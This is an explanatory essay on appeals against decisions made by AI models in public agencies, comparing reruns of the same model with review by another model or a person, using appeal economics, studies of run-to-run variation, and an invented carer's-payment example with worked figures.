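# Appeals against decisions made by an AI model: rerunning it, asking another model or asking a person

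## What an appeal is for and what a rerun changes

An appeal is a request that someone look again at a decision. Courts hear appeals against judgments, tribunals hear them against government departments, and many agencies that pay benefits or issue visas have a second official review refusals. These arrangements developed around human deciders. An agency can now have an AI model read a claimant's file and make the first decision to grant or refuse, which makes a new kind of second look possible. An official who is given the same case twice will remember it, but a model ordinarily carries nothing over from one case to the next, so the agency can run the file through it again in seconds, even a hundred times, and each time the model decides as if for the first time.

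A run is one pass of a case through the model, ending in a decision. A rerun is another run of the same version of the model on the same case file. An agency that uses a model can handle appeals in three ways. It can rerun the case and let the new result decide the appeal, send the file to a different model, such as one built by another company, or give the file to a person who has the power to change the decision. A rerun is the cheapest and quickest option, so an agency with a backlog will find it tempting. Whether it is an adequate appeal depends on what an appeal is for.

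### The jobs an appeal does

The most obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct errors. A benefits office can wrongly refuse someone who meets the legal conditions or wrongly pay someone who does not. Appeals mostly catch wrong refusals, because people rarely complain about money they have received.

Appeals also help an agency treat like cases alike. Officials differ in temperament and habit, and a body that reviews many of their decisions can correct those that are out of step with the rest. The Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), an Australian guide for people who draft legislation, gives the main aim as a decision that is "correct and preferable". Correct means lawful, and preferable means the best lawful option on the facts where the law leaves more than one. The guide treats consistency as a longer-term aim. A model can be consistent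 and still fail the main aim. If it makes the same mistake about every carer, it treats them all alike, and an agency that checked only for consistency would miss the mistake.

People who lose a claim also want a hearing and an explanation. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists what Australian administrative law offers people who dispute a government decision, as a guide for designers of automated systems. Good practice is to warn the person that a refusal is likely and let them respond. After the decision, the person can ask for a statement of reasons, with the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the grounds of the decision. The paper's example of a system without these protections is in Houston, where a school district used a statistical score to evaluate teachers and sometimes to dismiss them. The company behind the score kept its method secret,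 and teachers persuaded a court that they had too little information to challenge their dismissals. A rerun provides neither a hearing nor an explanation. It uses the same file, which contains nothing the claimant has said since the refusal.

The last purpose of an appeal is to teach whoever made the first decision. Cowan et al. (2017), in *Reconsidering mandatory reconsideration*, studied the internal review that British benefit claimants must go through before a tribunal will hear them. They suggest that this review, whatever its failings as a check for the individual, may under some conditions improve first decisions generally. An official who learns that a tribunal has overturned her decision may decide the next case differently. A deployed model doesn't change when its decisions are overturned, so the agency needs someone whose job is to notice patterns in the overturned decisions and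 then rewrite the instructions, retrain the model or replace it.

An agency need not care about every purpose of an appeal equally, but it should know which ones it cares about. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Agency Appellate Systems* (2020) recommends that agencies first settle and publish the purpose of their appeals, because the purpose determines which cases to hear and how closely to review them. It also recommends that they pass important appeal decisions down to the people who make first decisions, and tell rule writers about recurring problems.

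### Shavell's account of error correction

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave an economic reason to spend money on appeals rather than on better first decisions. Improving the first stage costs money in every case, while an appeal body hears only the cases that someone brings to it. Appeals also make use of what claimants know about their own cases. A claimant whose rent the agency has copied down wrongly knows what her rent is, and she is more likely to appeal than a neighbour who can see that his refusal was fair.

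Let G be what the claimant gains if the refusal is overturned, and C the burden of appealing in money, time and worry, valued in money. Let q be the chance that the appeal body overturns a wrong refusal, and r the chance that it overturns a correct one. A wrongly refused person has reason to appeal when qG is greater than C, and a rightly refused person when rG is greater than C. So long as q is larger than r, any C between rG and qG gives only the wrongly refused reason to appeal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the payment is worth 2,000, q is 70% and r is 20%. An appeal is then worth 1,400 to the wrongly refused and 400 to the rightly refused, so if C is 900, only the wrongly refused have reason to appeal. If C falls outside the range, the state can move it with a fee or a subsidy.

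An appeal stage is worth having when K, the cost of hearing an appeal, is less than qH, where H is the harm that an uncorrected error does. Without appeals, each error does harm H. With them, the average loss per error is K plus (1 − q)H, the harm from errors that the appeal body misses.

Real claimants will not sort themselves so neatly, because many cannot tell whether a refusal was lawful, and some who can will be too ill or tired to appeal. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, put the share of US appeals that fail at about three-quarters, which makes the reversal rate (the share of decided appeals that change the first decision) roughly one in four. That is compatible with his account, because wronged people may still be far more common among those who appeal than among those who do not. But it means that either many people with weak cases appeal or the appeal courts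 miss many errors.

The account also requires the reviewer to decide on the case and ignore the fact that someone appealed. If the reviewer reasoned that only wronged people appeal and reversed every refusal, people who were rightly refused would start appealing too, and appeals would no longer separate the two groups. Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell for assuming that judges will not make this inference, and Shavell (1996) defended the assumption in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*.

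The possibility of an appeal can also improve decisions when nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decider who foresees which decisions would provoke an appeal and stays just inside that limit, so that in the simplest version no appeals occur. The less an appeal costs the parties, the closer the decisions come to the right one. The effect is weaker for benefits such as American social security awards, Shavell's example, because only the claimant can appeal, so the threat deters wrongful refusals but not over-generous awards. When an AI model makes the decisions, the threat has to influence the staff who choose and instruct it, since the model has no career to protect.

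If a rerun replaces the appeal body, the chances q and r become properties of the model: q is the chance that another run grants a claim the model wrongly refused, and r is the chance that it grants a claim the model rightly refused. The chance q need not be much higher than r, and for some kinds of model both are zero. If appealing means pressing a button, the cost C also falls to almost nothing. The rightly refused then have a reason to appeal too whenever r is above zero. Appeals no longer separate them from the wrongly refused, which is what made appeals economical. K falls as well, though, so the agency has less need to economise.

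### Fresh review, checking for faults and sending back

Appeal bodies work in different ways, and rerunning the model doesn't exactly match any of them. In a fresh review, which lawyers call review de novo, the reviewer decides the whole case again. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Reviewing the merits of a case* describes an independent person who stands "in the shoes" of the original decider and considers the facts, law and policy again. The reviewer can often take new evidence, and may reach a different result even if they think the original decision was right when the official made it.

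A narrower kind of review checks only whether the decider followed a lawful process and had evidence for the findings. If so, the reviewer leaves the decision alone, even if they would have decided differently. ACUS suggests that agencies consider this more deferential standard for findings of fact, partly to save time and money.

A reviewer who finds a fault in a decision but may not replace it sends it back, which is called remittal. Lyons and colleagues explain that an Australian court on judicial review can order the original decision maker to decide again but cannot make the new decision itself.

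A rerun resembles a fresh review in that the model goes through the whole case again. But the Administrative Review Council defines merits review, the Australian name for fresh review, as reconsideration by someone "other than the primary decision-maker", and in a rerun the same model decides again. In that respect a rerun is closer to a court sending a case back to the original official. However, the court explains what went wrong, and the official is supposed to avoid it the next time, whereas in a rerun nobody has found a fault and the model receives no correction. Lyons and colleagues ask whether review by algorithm would "simply result in the same decision". The answer depends on the kind of program that made the decision.

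### What "rerun" means for a formula, a scoring model and a language model

Some automated decisions follow a fixed formula, such as adding up a household's income, subtracting an allowance and comparing the result with a limit. The same inputs always give the same answer, so a rerun checks only that the computer is working. The Administrative Review Council considers decisions that follow automatically from set circumstances unsuitable for merits review, unless people can disagree about whether those circumstances occurred, in which case the review covers only the facts.

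A scoring model is a statistical program, trained on past cases, that turns a file into a number, such as a risk of fraud. The agency refuses or investigates cases that score above some threshold. Here too, the same file gets the same score until someone retrains the model. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, which covers medical software, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. Its examples include look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. A claimant who appeals in June against a score from March may get a different one, but only if the agency has changed the model in between, and strictly that is no longer a rerun.

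A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It can read letters, forms and medical notes and write a decision with reasons. Its decisions may differ from one run to the next on an identical case, which is called run-to-run variation. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that a model extracting legal issues from court judgments can vary in this way even at the settings meant to remove chance.

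Agencies can also combine these kinds of system. A language model might extract the income figures from payslips and pass them to a formula. A rerun could then change the outcome only if the language model extracted different figures.

### Four ways a refusal can be wrong

Consider a benefits agency that uses a language model to decide claims. The agency, its payment and its figures are all invented. A woman who looks after her mother applies for a carer's payment and receives this letter:

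> We have refused your claim. The carer's payment is for people who care for a disabled person for at least 30 hours a week. Your diary shows 24 hours of care. We did not count another eight hours you spent sitting with your mother, because keeping someone company is not care.

Suppose that she does meet the legal conditions, so that this is a wrong refusal. At least four things could have gone wrong.

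The facts in the file may be wrong or missing. Perhaps the scanner skipped a second sheet of her diary that covered the weekends. A rerun would use the same incomplete file and come out at 24 hours again. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, a woman whose bank rejects her mortgage application because its automated system has her debts wrong. They argue that the best protection is to have people confirm their records directly, after which the bank can put the corrected application through the system again. That is sensible, but any change in the decision would come from the correction rather than the rerun.

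The rule may be wrong. For example, Parliament may have lowered the threshold to 20 hours in April, but nobody updated the instructions the agency gives the model. Every rerun would still hold her to 30 hours. The remedy is to change the instructions and then look for everyone else the agency has refused under the old threshold.

A model may have the right facts and the right rule and still go wrong on nearly every run. Suppose the law counts time spent watching over someone who would be unsafe alone, and the diary reads "sat with Mum so she wouldn't wander off". If the model almost always classes this as company, that is a repeated error, meaning a wrong decision made on most or all runs of a case. Huang and Grote give an example from scoring models, in which a hospital's program rates a vegan as likely to suffer chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. This patient has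 thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The program may be 95% accurate overall, but it will misjudge him every time. Rerunning a case with a repeated error mostly produces the same wrong decision, and several identical refusals can look like confirmation.

Or the model may be inconsistent about this. On some runs it counts the eight hours, reaches 32 and grants the claim, but the run that produced her letter happened to go the other way. This is the only source of error that a rerun can reliably address, and even here it gives her only a chance of a different answer. It gives a similar chance to a man who really was only keeping his mother company, and in his case a changed answer would be a wrong grant.

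Both kinds of fault can occur in one model on one set of questions. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested several models on 30 questions about contracts, asking each question twelve times, three times under each of four ways of setting the task. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 21 questions correctly all twelve times, gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on four, and changed its answer on the other five.

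The carer cannot tell from her letter which of these happened to her. She may spot the missing weekends if she compares the 24 hours with her copy of the diary, and an adviser may know about the new threshold. But the sentence about the eight hours would look the same whether the model refuses her claim on every run or on half of them. The agency cannot tell how often the model refuses her claim from the single run it has on record.

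## Recording a decision and measuring how often a rerun changes it

To find out how often the model refuses the carer's claim, the agency has to run the claim again, perhaps many times. That works only if the agency kept everything the first run depended on. If the rulebook or the model has since changed and nobody recorded it, the agency cannot tell whether a different decision is due to the change or to chance.

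### What the agency has to keep

The agency needs the case file exactly as it went into the model, not just the papers in the archive. If the scanner skipped the second sheet of the carer's diary and a clerk scans both sheets for the appeal, the second decision rests on a different file. Much smaller differences can matter too. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested whether models' decisions change with details that should not count, such as a person's name. For comparison, it also tested 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or in one synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". The decision flipped in about 5% of these pairs. That figure includes run-to-run variation, so some would have flipped with no edit at all. To measure that variation, an agency has to rerun the model on an identical file.

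The record also needs the instructions, meaning the standing text that sets out the conditions for the payment and the form a decision should take. Many systems also search the rulebook for passages relevant to the claim and add them to the request. The agency has to save those passages with the case, because the rulebook changes. If the threshold fell from 30 hours to 20 in April and a search in June finds the new rule, the carer will get a different decision because of the rule change, not chance.

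An agency also needs to know which version of the model made a decision. Suppliers often offer a general name that reaches whichever release is current, alongside names for dated releases. An agency that uses a dated name has a pinned version, meaning that later calls reach the same release. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and its probability instead of a written answer. The requests went to the name "jev-latest", and the main runs did not log which version answered. A separate check on the same day did, and all 2,250 of its requests reached version 1.13.0, so the main runs probably used that version too. An agency defending a decision from eighteen months ago will have no same-day check from which to infer the version.

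The agency should keep the whole output, including any reasoning that came before the decision. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI in public services, Yorke (2026) lost the raw outputs of one experiment along with the cloud environment that stored them. Only labels and scores survived, for eight of the 17 configurations. Where a system turns a probability into a decision, the record also needs the probability and the cut-off applied. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a company's system that stores both for each decision, with the model version, the final outcome and an identifier for the input. The identifier helps only if the agency also keeps an unchanged copy of the file it points to.

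Two items remain, the sampling settings and the random seed, and they need some explanation.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls the draw. At temperature 1 the program uses the probabilities as they are. At any other temperature T above 0 it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model is classing the carer's eight disputed hours and gives "company" 60% and "supervision" 40%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 0.2 it becomes 88 to 12. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token.

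The draws come from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same series. Hosted models often vary between runs even with a fixed seed or at temperature 0, although in principle either should make a run repeatable.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced why a model can give different answers to the same input. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. The company pointed out that the calculations a model uses to produce text don't normally depend on the order in which a chip's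 parallel processors finish, which can vary and which many engineers had blamed for the differences.

The variation comes from other people's requests. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the software splits up its sums. The carer's claim might be processed with three others in the early morning and with thirty at noon, and the probabilities would differ by a tiny amount. This usually doesn't change the output, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then differs too.

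The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that give the same result whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

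Repeatable software is slower. In a test with a smaller model on one graphics chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvement, about 60% longer than the standard. An agency that decides thousands of claims could probably accept the extra time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same approach later that month in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. An agency that buys access to a model on a supplier's servers can use this approach only if the supplier offers it.

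*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) found that the number and type of graphics chips can also change a model's answers. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change the working that follows. An agency that wants exact repeatability should therefore record the chips and the serving software too.

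A repeatable decision can still be wrong. If the carer's case is close to a tie, a repeatable system at temperature 0 will either refuse her every time or grant her claim every time, depending on details of rounding. Rerunning it at temperature 0 will then never help her, and the agency will not learn that the case was close. The agency therefore needs to replay the case with the original seed and settings, to check that the recorded decision came from the recorded file. It also needs to rerun the case with new seeds at a temperature above 0, to see how often the decision changes.

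### When the supplier retires the version

Pinning a model version works only while the supplier keeps that version running. After that, a request that names the old version fails or goes to a newer model, whose decision is little evidence of how often the old model would have refused. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave the exact version of each of the three models in their main experiment, but warned that they could not guarantee the results would be reproducible because suppliers change their systems out of sight.

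Appeals can arrive months after a refusal, and a court may look at one years later. To be able to rerun the same model then, an agency could run an open model on its own machines and keep the files, or negotiate a contract that keeps a version available until the last appeal deadline has passed. A cheaper option is to run every refused claim, say, ten more times on the day of the decision and store the results. But an agency that knows its model granted the carer's claim on five of those ten runs can hardly send her a letter that treats the refusal as settled.

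### Fixing the seed in advance

If a rerun can change a decision, an official can misuse reruns to get the decision they want. If the model refuses a certain claim on one run in five, an official who runs the claim ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one refusal, complete with reasons. The official can then file that run and delete the others. An official could use the same method to grant a friend's claim.

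*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article, discusses how someone could rerun a program that uses chance until it gives the result they want. Looking at the result wouldn't reveal the reruns, because the program could properly have produced it on the first run. Computers make this easier because they can try thousands of outcomes in minutes, while a lottery machine full of numbered balls can produce only a few draws an hour.

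One proposal is to rewrite the program so that all its random choices follow from one recorded seed, and to make sure that nobody can pick the seed. The seed can combine several numbers: a random number from a trusted outside source, a secret number the agency fixed beforehand, a number that belongs to the case, such as a social security number, and a number the applicant writes on the form. The agency publishes a commitment to its secret number, which is a string of characters computed from the number that does not reveal it. When the agency later discloses the number, anyone can check that it matches the string. The agency should also fix the order in which it takes cases, since it could otherwise reorder them to match people with convenient seeds.

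If the agency commits to its instructions, the case file and the decision as well as the seed, nobody can change the log afterwards without being detected. An agency that allows reruns on appeal could also commit, before any claim comes in, to how many reruns an appellant gets and how the seeds for those reruns are computed.

Kroll and colleagues worked out the idea for the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which needs only a short program. The lottery picks applicants for 50,000 immigrant visas a year, and entrants sometimes suspect manipulation. The researchers note that the scheme works only if the system records every input from its surroundings. A language model on a shared server doesn't meet this condition, because its arithmetic depends on what other customers send. Committing to the seed therefore binds the agency fully only if the model runs on a server that gives the same result at any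 load. With an ordinary hosted model, the more realistic safeguard is a log of every request, held by someone other than the official, which would show the nine deleted runs.

### Accuracy and self-agreement

Let p be the chance that a single run decides a case correctly. If the model always gets the case right, p is 1. If it gets the case wrong on nearly every run, p is close to 0. If reruns split about evenly over the carer's eight hours, p for her case is near a half.

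The accuracy A is the average of p over all cases. Two independent runs of one case agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Self-agreement S, the share of cases in which two independent runs reach the same decision, is therefore the average of p² + (1 − p)². That expression equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is (1 − S)/2.

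This is useful because p(1 − p) is also the chance that the first run is wrong and the rerun is right. The share of first decisions that are wrong is 1 − A. Dividing one by the other gives

share of wrong decisions that one rerun corrects = (1 − S) / (2(1 − A)).

The chance that the first run is right and the rerun wrong is p(1 − p) too, and the share of first decisions that are right is A, so

share of right decisions that one rerun spoils = (1 − S) / (2A).

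If an agency reran every case and let the second result stand, it would on average spoil as many decisions as it corrected. Any benefit has to come from choosing which cases to rerun. Appeals do this by limiting reruns to people who were refused. A rerun that turns a refusal into an approval corrects an error if the person meets the conditions and introduces one if they don't.

The formulas assume two possible outcomes, independent runs, and a rerun that uses the same model version on the same file. They also need separate figures for people who meet the conditions and people who do not, because a model may be cautious and make most of its mistakes in one direction.

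Self-agreement is easy to measure because nobody has to know the right answer. The agency runs each claim in a sample of old claims twice. Two or three runs on many claims give a better estimate of average self-agreement than twenty runs on a few. With 1,000 claims and a true self-agreement rate S of 0.94, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.925 and 0.955. Accuracy is harder to measure because experienced officials have to decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's decisions, and they will sometimes be wrong too.

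S does not measure whether rewording the file would change the model's decision. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which studied models that mark other models' answers, found that repeated calls and reworded instructions test different kinds of stability, and that a model can gain one while losing the other. So even if an agency lowers the temperature until its reruns agree, its model may still treat two carers differently because one wrote "sat with" and the other wrote "watched".

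### The invented agency's figures

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the agency for the carer's payment, of whom 6,000 meet the legal conditions and 4,000 do not. In each group, the model's accuracy is 0.90 and its self-agreement is 0.94. The agency and the figures are fictional. One run per claim gives the following results.

| | Meet the conditions | Do not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 6,000 | 4,000 |
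| Right decisions | 5,400 grants | 3,600 refusals |
| Wrong decisions | 600 refusals | 400 grants |

One rerun corrects 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, of the 600 wrong refusals. It also turns 0.06 / 1.80, or 3.3%, of the 3,600 correct refusals into wrong grants. The second rate is much lower, but it applies to six times as many people.

The model agrees with itself 94% of the time but corrects few of its mistakes on a rerun, because the mistakes are concentrated in certain claims. For example, of 6,000 eligible claims, it might grant 5,040 on every run, refuse 240 on every run and have an even chance of granting each of the other 720. The first run would then refuse the 240 and half of the 720, or 600 in total. A rerun would grant half of the 360 refused by chance, which corrects 180 of the 600 wrong refusals, or 30%. If every eligible claim instead had the same 90% chance of success, self-agreement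 would be only 0.82, and a rerun would correct 90% of wrong refusals.

Other patterns fit the same two numbers. The model might always refuse 343 eligible claims and decide another 857 correctly on 70% of runs. One rerun would still correct 180 refusals, but many reruns would have different effects in the two patterns. An agency that plans to run each appeal many times needs to know the pattern as well as the averages.

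### What the published tests found

A study of literature screening is a good check on the formulas because it had a yes-or-no decision and a record of which answers were right. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice over 1,131 records to decide which to keep for a research review. Of the 316 that belonged in the review, both runs kept 247, both missed 40, the first run alone kept 14 and the rerun alone kept 15. The rerun therefore recovered 15 of the 55 that the first run missed, or 27%. The formula gives just under 27% for the accuracy and self-agreement of these runs.

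The first run correctly excluded 583 records that did not belong, but the rerun included 40 of them. This would be equivalent to deciding rejected applicants' appeals by rerunning the model. Of the 55 rejections that the rerun reversed, 15 had been mistakes and 40 had been correct.

Few studies have rerun models on legal decisions. The closest is by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who took 500 cases in which a US federal appeals court had split two to one. They had a model condense each case into five paragraphs, three for the facts and one for each side's best arguments. They then asked each of three leading models 20 times per case, at temperature 0, which party should win. They counted a model as unstable on a case unless all 20 answers agreed. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

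These versions date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. The questions were deliberately hard, since the judges had disagreed on them, so the rates for routine benefit claims should be lower. The percentages also can't be used in place of 1 − S, because a question counts as unstable even when 19 answers agree and only one differs, and two of those answers picked at random would match 90% of the time.

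A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how the model weighed the arguments. The model could therefore give the carer reasonable-sounding reasons for a refusal when another run would have given equally reasonable-sounding reasons to pay her.

Two other studies used legal material without deciding anyone's case. In one, *From Judgments to Issues*, a model produced different lists of legal issues in two runs, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The lists matched with an F1 score of 78.3% (a measure of overlap, where 100% means identical), about as well as the model matched a human expert. Listing issues has many possible answers, so it leaves more room for variation than choosing between grant and refuse.

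The other study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), tested models on marking essays written for a mock Thai bar exam. Three of the models marked 15 answers three times each at temperature 0, with different seeds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 against itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. These are newer models and their marks barely changed, but 15 essays is a small sample, and they had a model answer to mark against, which a benefits agency doesn't have for a new claim.

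The nearest administrative example is Yorke's public-services study of November 2026. It used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and ran the same setup five times in one day. On average, two runs gave different labels to 2.78% of the questions, and 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once across the five runs. The study used the supplier's general name for the model instead of a pinned version. It tested other setups in April and ran these repeats in September, so Yorke could not tell whether differences between the April and September results came from the setup or from a change in the model.

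The labels matched the human coding for about 70% of the questions. If that also held for the repeats, a rerun would correct at most 4.6% of the wrong labels. This is an upper limit because, with 21 topics, a wrong label can change into another wrong label. The model was very consistent and often wrong, so rerunning it would be a poor way to appeal. Some of the labels counted as wrong are debatable, since a question about a women's refuge could count as crime or as social welfare.

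Yorke (2026) also ran a larger rerun experiment, reported in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, in which GPT-4.1 judged which of two models had better answered each of 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard test. This time Yorke pinned the model version, set the temperature to 0 and did all the runs on one day. The overall score moved by about a point between runs, but the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss. Changes in one direction mostly cancelled changes in the other. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards its rival. Neither this task nor sorting questions into topics is a decision about a person, but an agency that monitored only its overall grant rate could likewise see a steady figure while individual claimants got different decisions.

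Earlier runs of the same test, in May and August, used an unpinned model name, and about 19% of outcomes changed between them. That is no more than changed in a day with the pinned version. An unpinned name therefore does not always lead to more changes, but the test could only show this by comparing it with a pinned version.

Yorke also found that between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun when the model reasoned before its verdict, compared with between 2.0% and 7.0% when it gave only the verdict. The verdict-only form also dropped some instructions in half of the setups and produced far more ties, so the two forms differed in more than consistency. Still, an agency that has to give reasons may have to accept more variation than one that asks only for a yes or no.

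Some decisions change on a rerun far more often than others. In Yorke's test, the verdict changed for 43.4% of the prompts that an earlier run had scored as a tie, against about 5% of those with a clear winner. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated 29 comparisons many times at temperature 1 with two small models. On average about 14% of verdicts flipped, but roughly a third of the comparisons never flipped and a few split almost evenly between the two verdicts. The agency example has a similar mixture of settled claims and claims that could go either way.

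If a model returns a probability with each decision, an agency could use the stored probabilities to pick out refusals that a rerun might change. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev marked a set of answers against a checklist five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All of those verdicts had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 items twice to five models of this kind. Four gave the same decision both times on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. However, these models don't write reasons for their decisions.

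No published study appears to have rerun a model on real benefit claims or asylum files and reported how often it agreed with itself. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) is the closest in subject. It gave eight models invented immigration cases, 20 times each at temperature 0.7, to test whether an emotional story would change their decisions. The stories shifted outcomes by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and by zero in the asylum cases. These averages don't show how often a rerun changes a decision, because a model could vary from run to run without any average shift. All five rules in the cases also compared a number or a date with a limit, such as the one-year deadline for claiming asylum in the US or a sponsor's minimum income. The carer's claim depends on a judgment about whether sitting with her mother counts as care. The split appeals, on which the older models so often contradicted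 themselves, also required judgment.

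## Rerunning the same model as the appeal

Rerunning the model on all 10,000 claims, grants included, and keeping the new results would not make the agency more accurate. About 600 decisions would change, 300 from wrong to right and 300 from right to wrong, so the agency would still get 9,000 right.

### Why it matters who appeals

A rerun on appeal can only turn refusals into grants. If the agency reran all 4,200 refusals, it would correct 180 of them and make 120 wrong grants, leaving 60 fewer wrong decisions. The rerun turns refusals into grants for (1 − S)/2, or 3%, of the applicants in each group, so the gain arises only because there are more eligible applicants (6,000) than ineligible ones (4,000). With 5,000 in each group, the corrections and the new errors would cancel out. Rerunning every refusal just makes the agency more generous, because an applicant now gets the payment if either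 of two runs grants it.

The people who appeal are not a random sample of the people refused. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of the wrongly refused appeal, which is 240 people, and 10% of the rightly refused, which is 360. Rerunning each appealed claim once corrects 30% of the 240, or 72, and turns 3.3% of the 360, or 12, into wrong grants. The reversal rate is 84 out of 600, or 14%. There are again 60 fewer wrong decisions, but the agency has rerun 600 claims instead of 4,200. If both groups had appealed at the same rate, 600 appeals would have produced about 26 corrections and 17 wrong grants. Shavell described this kind of sorting, which here makes 40% of the appealed refusals wrong, compared with 14% of all refusals.

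When rerun, the model again refuses 516 of the 600 appellants, but 168 of those, about one in three, meet the conditions. So a second refusal is weak evidence that the first was right. The low reversal rate is also weak evidence, because a model that never changed its answer would have a reversal rate of zero however many people it had wrongly refused.

### Which result should stand

An agency that allows reruns has to decide in advance which result counts. It could let the newest result replace the refusal, run the case several times and follow the majority, or pay if any run grants the claim. Comparing these rules requires an assumption about how errors are spread across claims, because the model's accuracy and its rate of agreement with itself don't determine that.

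A convenient assumption is that a claim's chance of a wrong run follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a shape set by two numbers. With 0.05 and 0.45, the average chance of a wrong run is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%, and two runs agree 94% of the time, as in the example. Because both numbers are well below 1, most claims have a chance near 0 or 1. The model decides the great majority correctly on nearly every run and a few wrongly on nearly every run, with few in between.

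The two numbers serve as a score of wrong runs against right ones, and each run adds 1 to the matching side. A claim that the model has wrongly refused once has a score of 1.05 to 0.45, so the chance that the next run is also wrong is 1.05/1.5, or 70%. If it is, the score becomes 2.05 to 0.45 and the chance rises to 82%, then to 87%, 90% and 92% with each further wrong run. Multiplying these five chances gives a 41% chance that all five reruns are wrong. The other 59% of the 240 wrongly refused appellants, about 141 people, would get at least one grant. For someone the model has rightly refused, the score starts at 0.05 to 1.45, which gives an 8.5% chance of at least one grant in five reruns, or 31 wrong grants among the 360.

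| Rule | Wrong refusals corrected (of 240) | Wrong grants made (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Newest result stands | 72 | 12 |
| Majority of five reruns | 65 | 8 |
| Any grant in five reruns | 141 | 31 |
| Any grant in twenty reruns | 184 | 51 |

Under the newest-result rule the number of reruns makes no difference, since the last of five is no better than a single one.

Researchers use the same curve to predict how often a model will solve a problem at least once in a given number of tries. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits it to counts of successes, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) follows that approach. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that under such a curve the share of problems still unsolved falls slowly, as a power of the number of tries. In the table, 99 wrongly refused people still have no grant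 after five reruns, and 56 still have none after twenty.

The curve is a guess about benefit claims. The earlier pattern, in which 343 eligible claims always fail and 857 succeed on 70% of runs, has the same averages but gives a different result. With that pattern, the any-grant rule with five reruns would correct about 103 wrong refusals instead of 141.

The any-grant rule corrects the most wrong refusals, but it could also lead more rightly refused people to appeal. If they learned that an appeal meant five more chances, and 40% of them appealed too, that would be 1,440 people. The five reruns would then make 122 wrong grants, nearly as many as the 141 corrections.

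### Why a majority vote entrenches repeated errors

A majority vote moves the result towards whatever the model decides most often. This helps a claimant whose refusal was a fluke, and it prevents some fluke grants. But if the model misreads a claim on most runs, extra votes make the wrong refusal more likely. In the example, a majority of five reruns corrects fewer wrong refusals than a single rerun does. With a very large number of votes, the appeal corrects about 61 wrong refusals, and the other 179 people lose every time.

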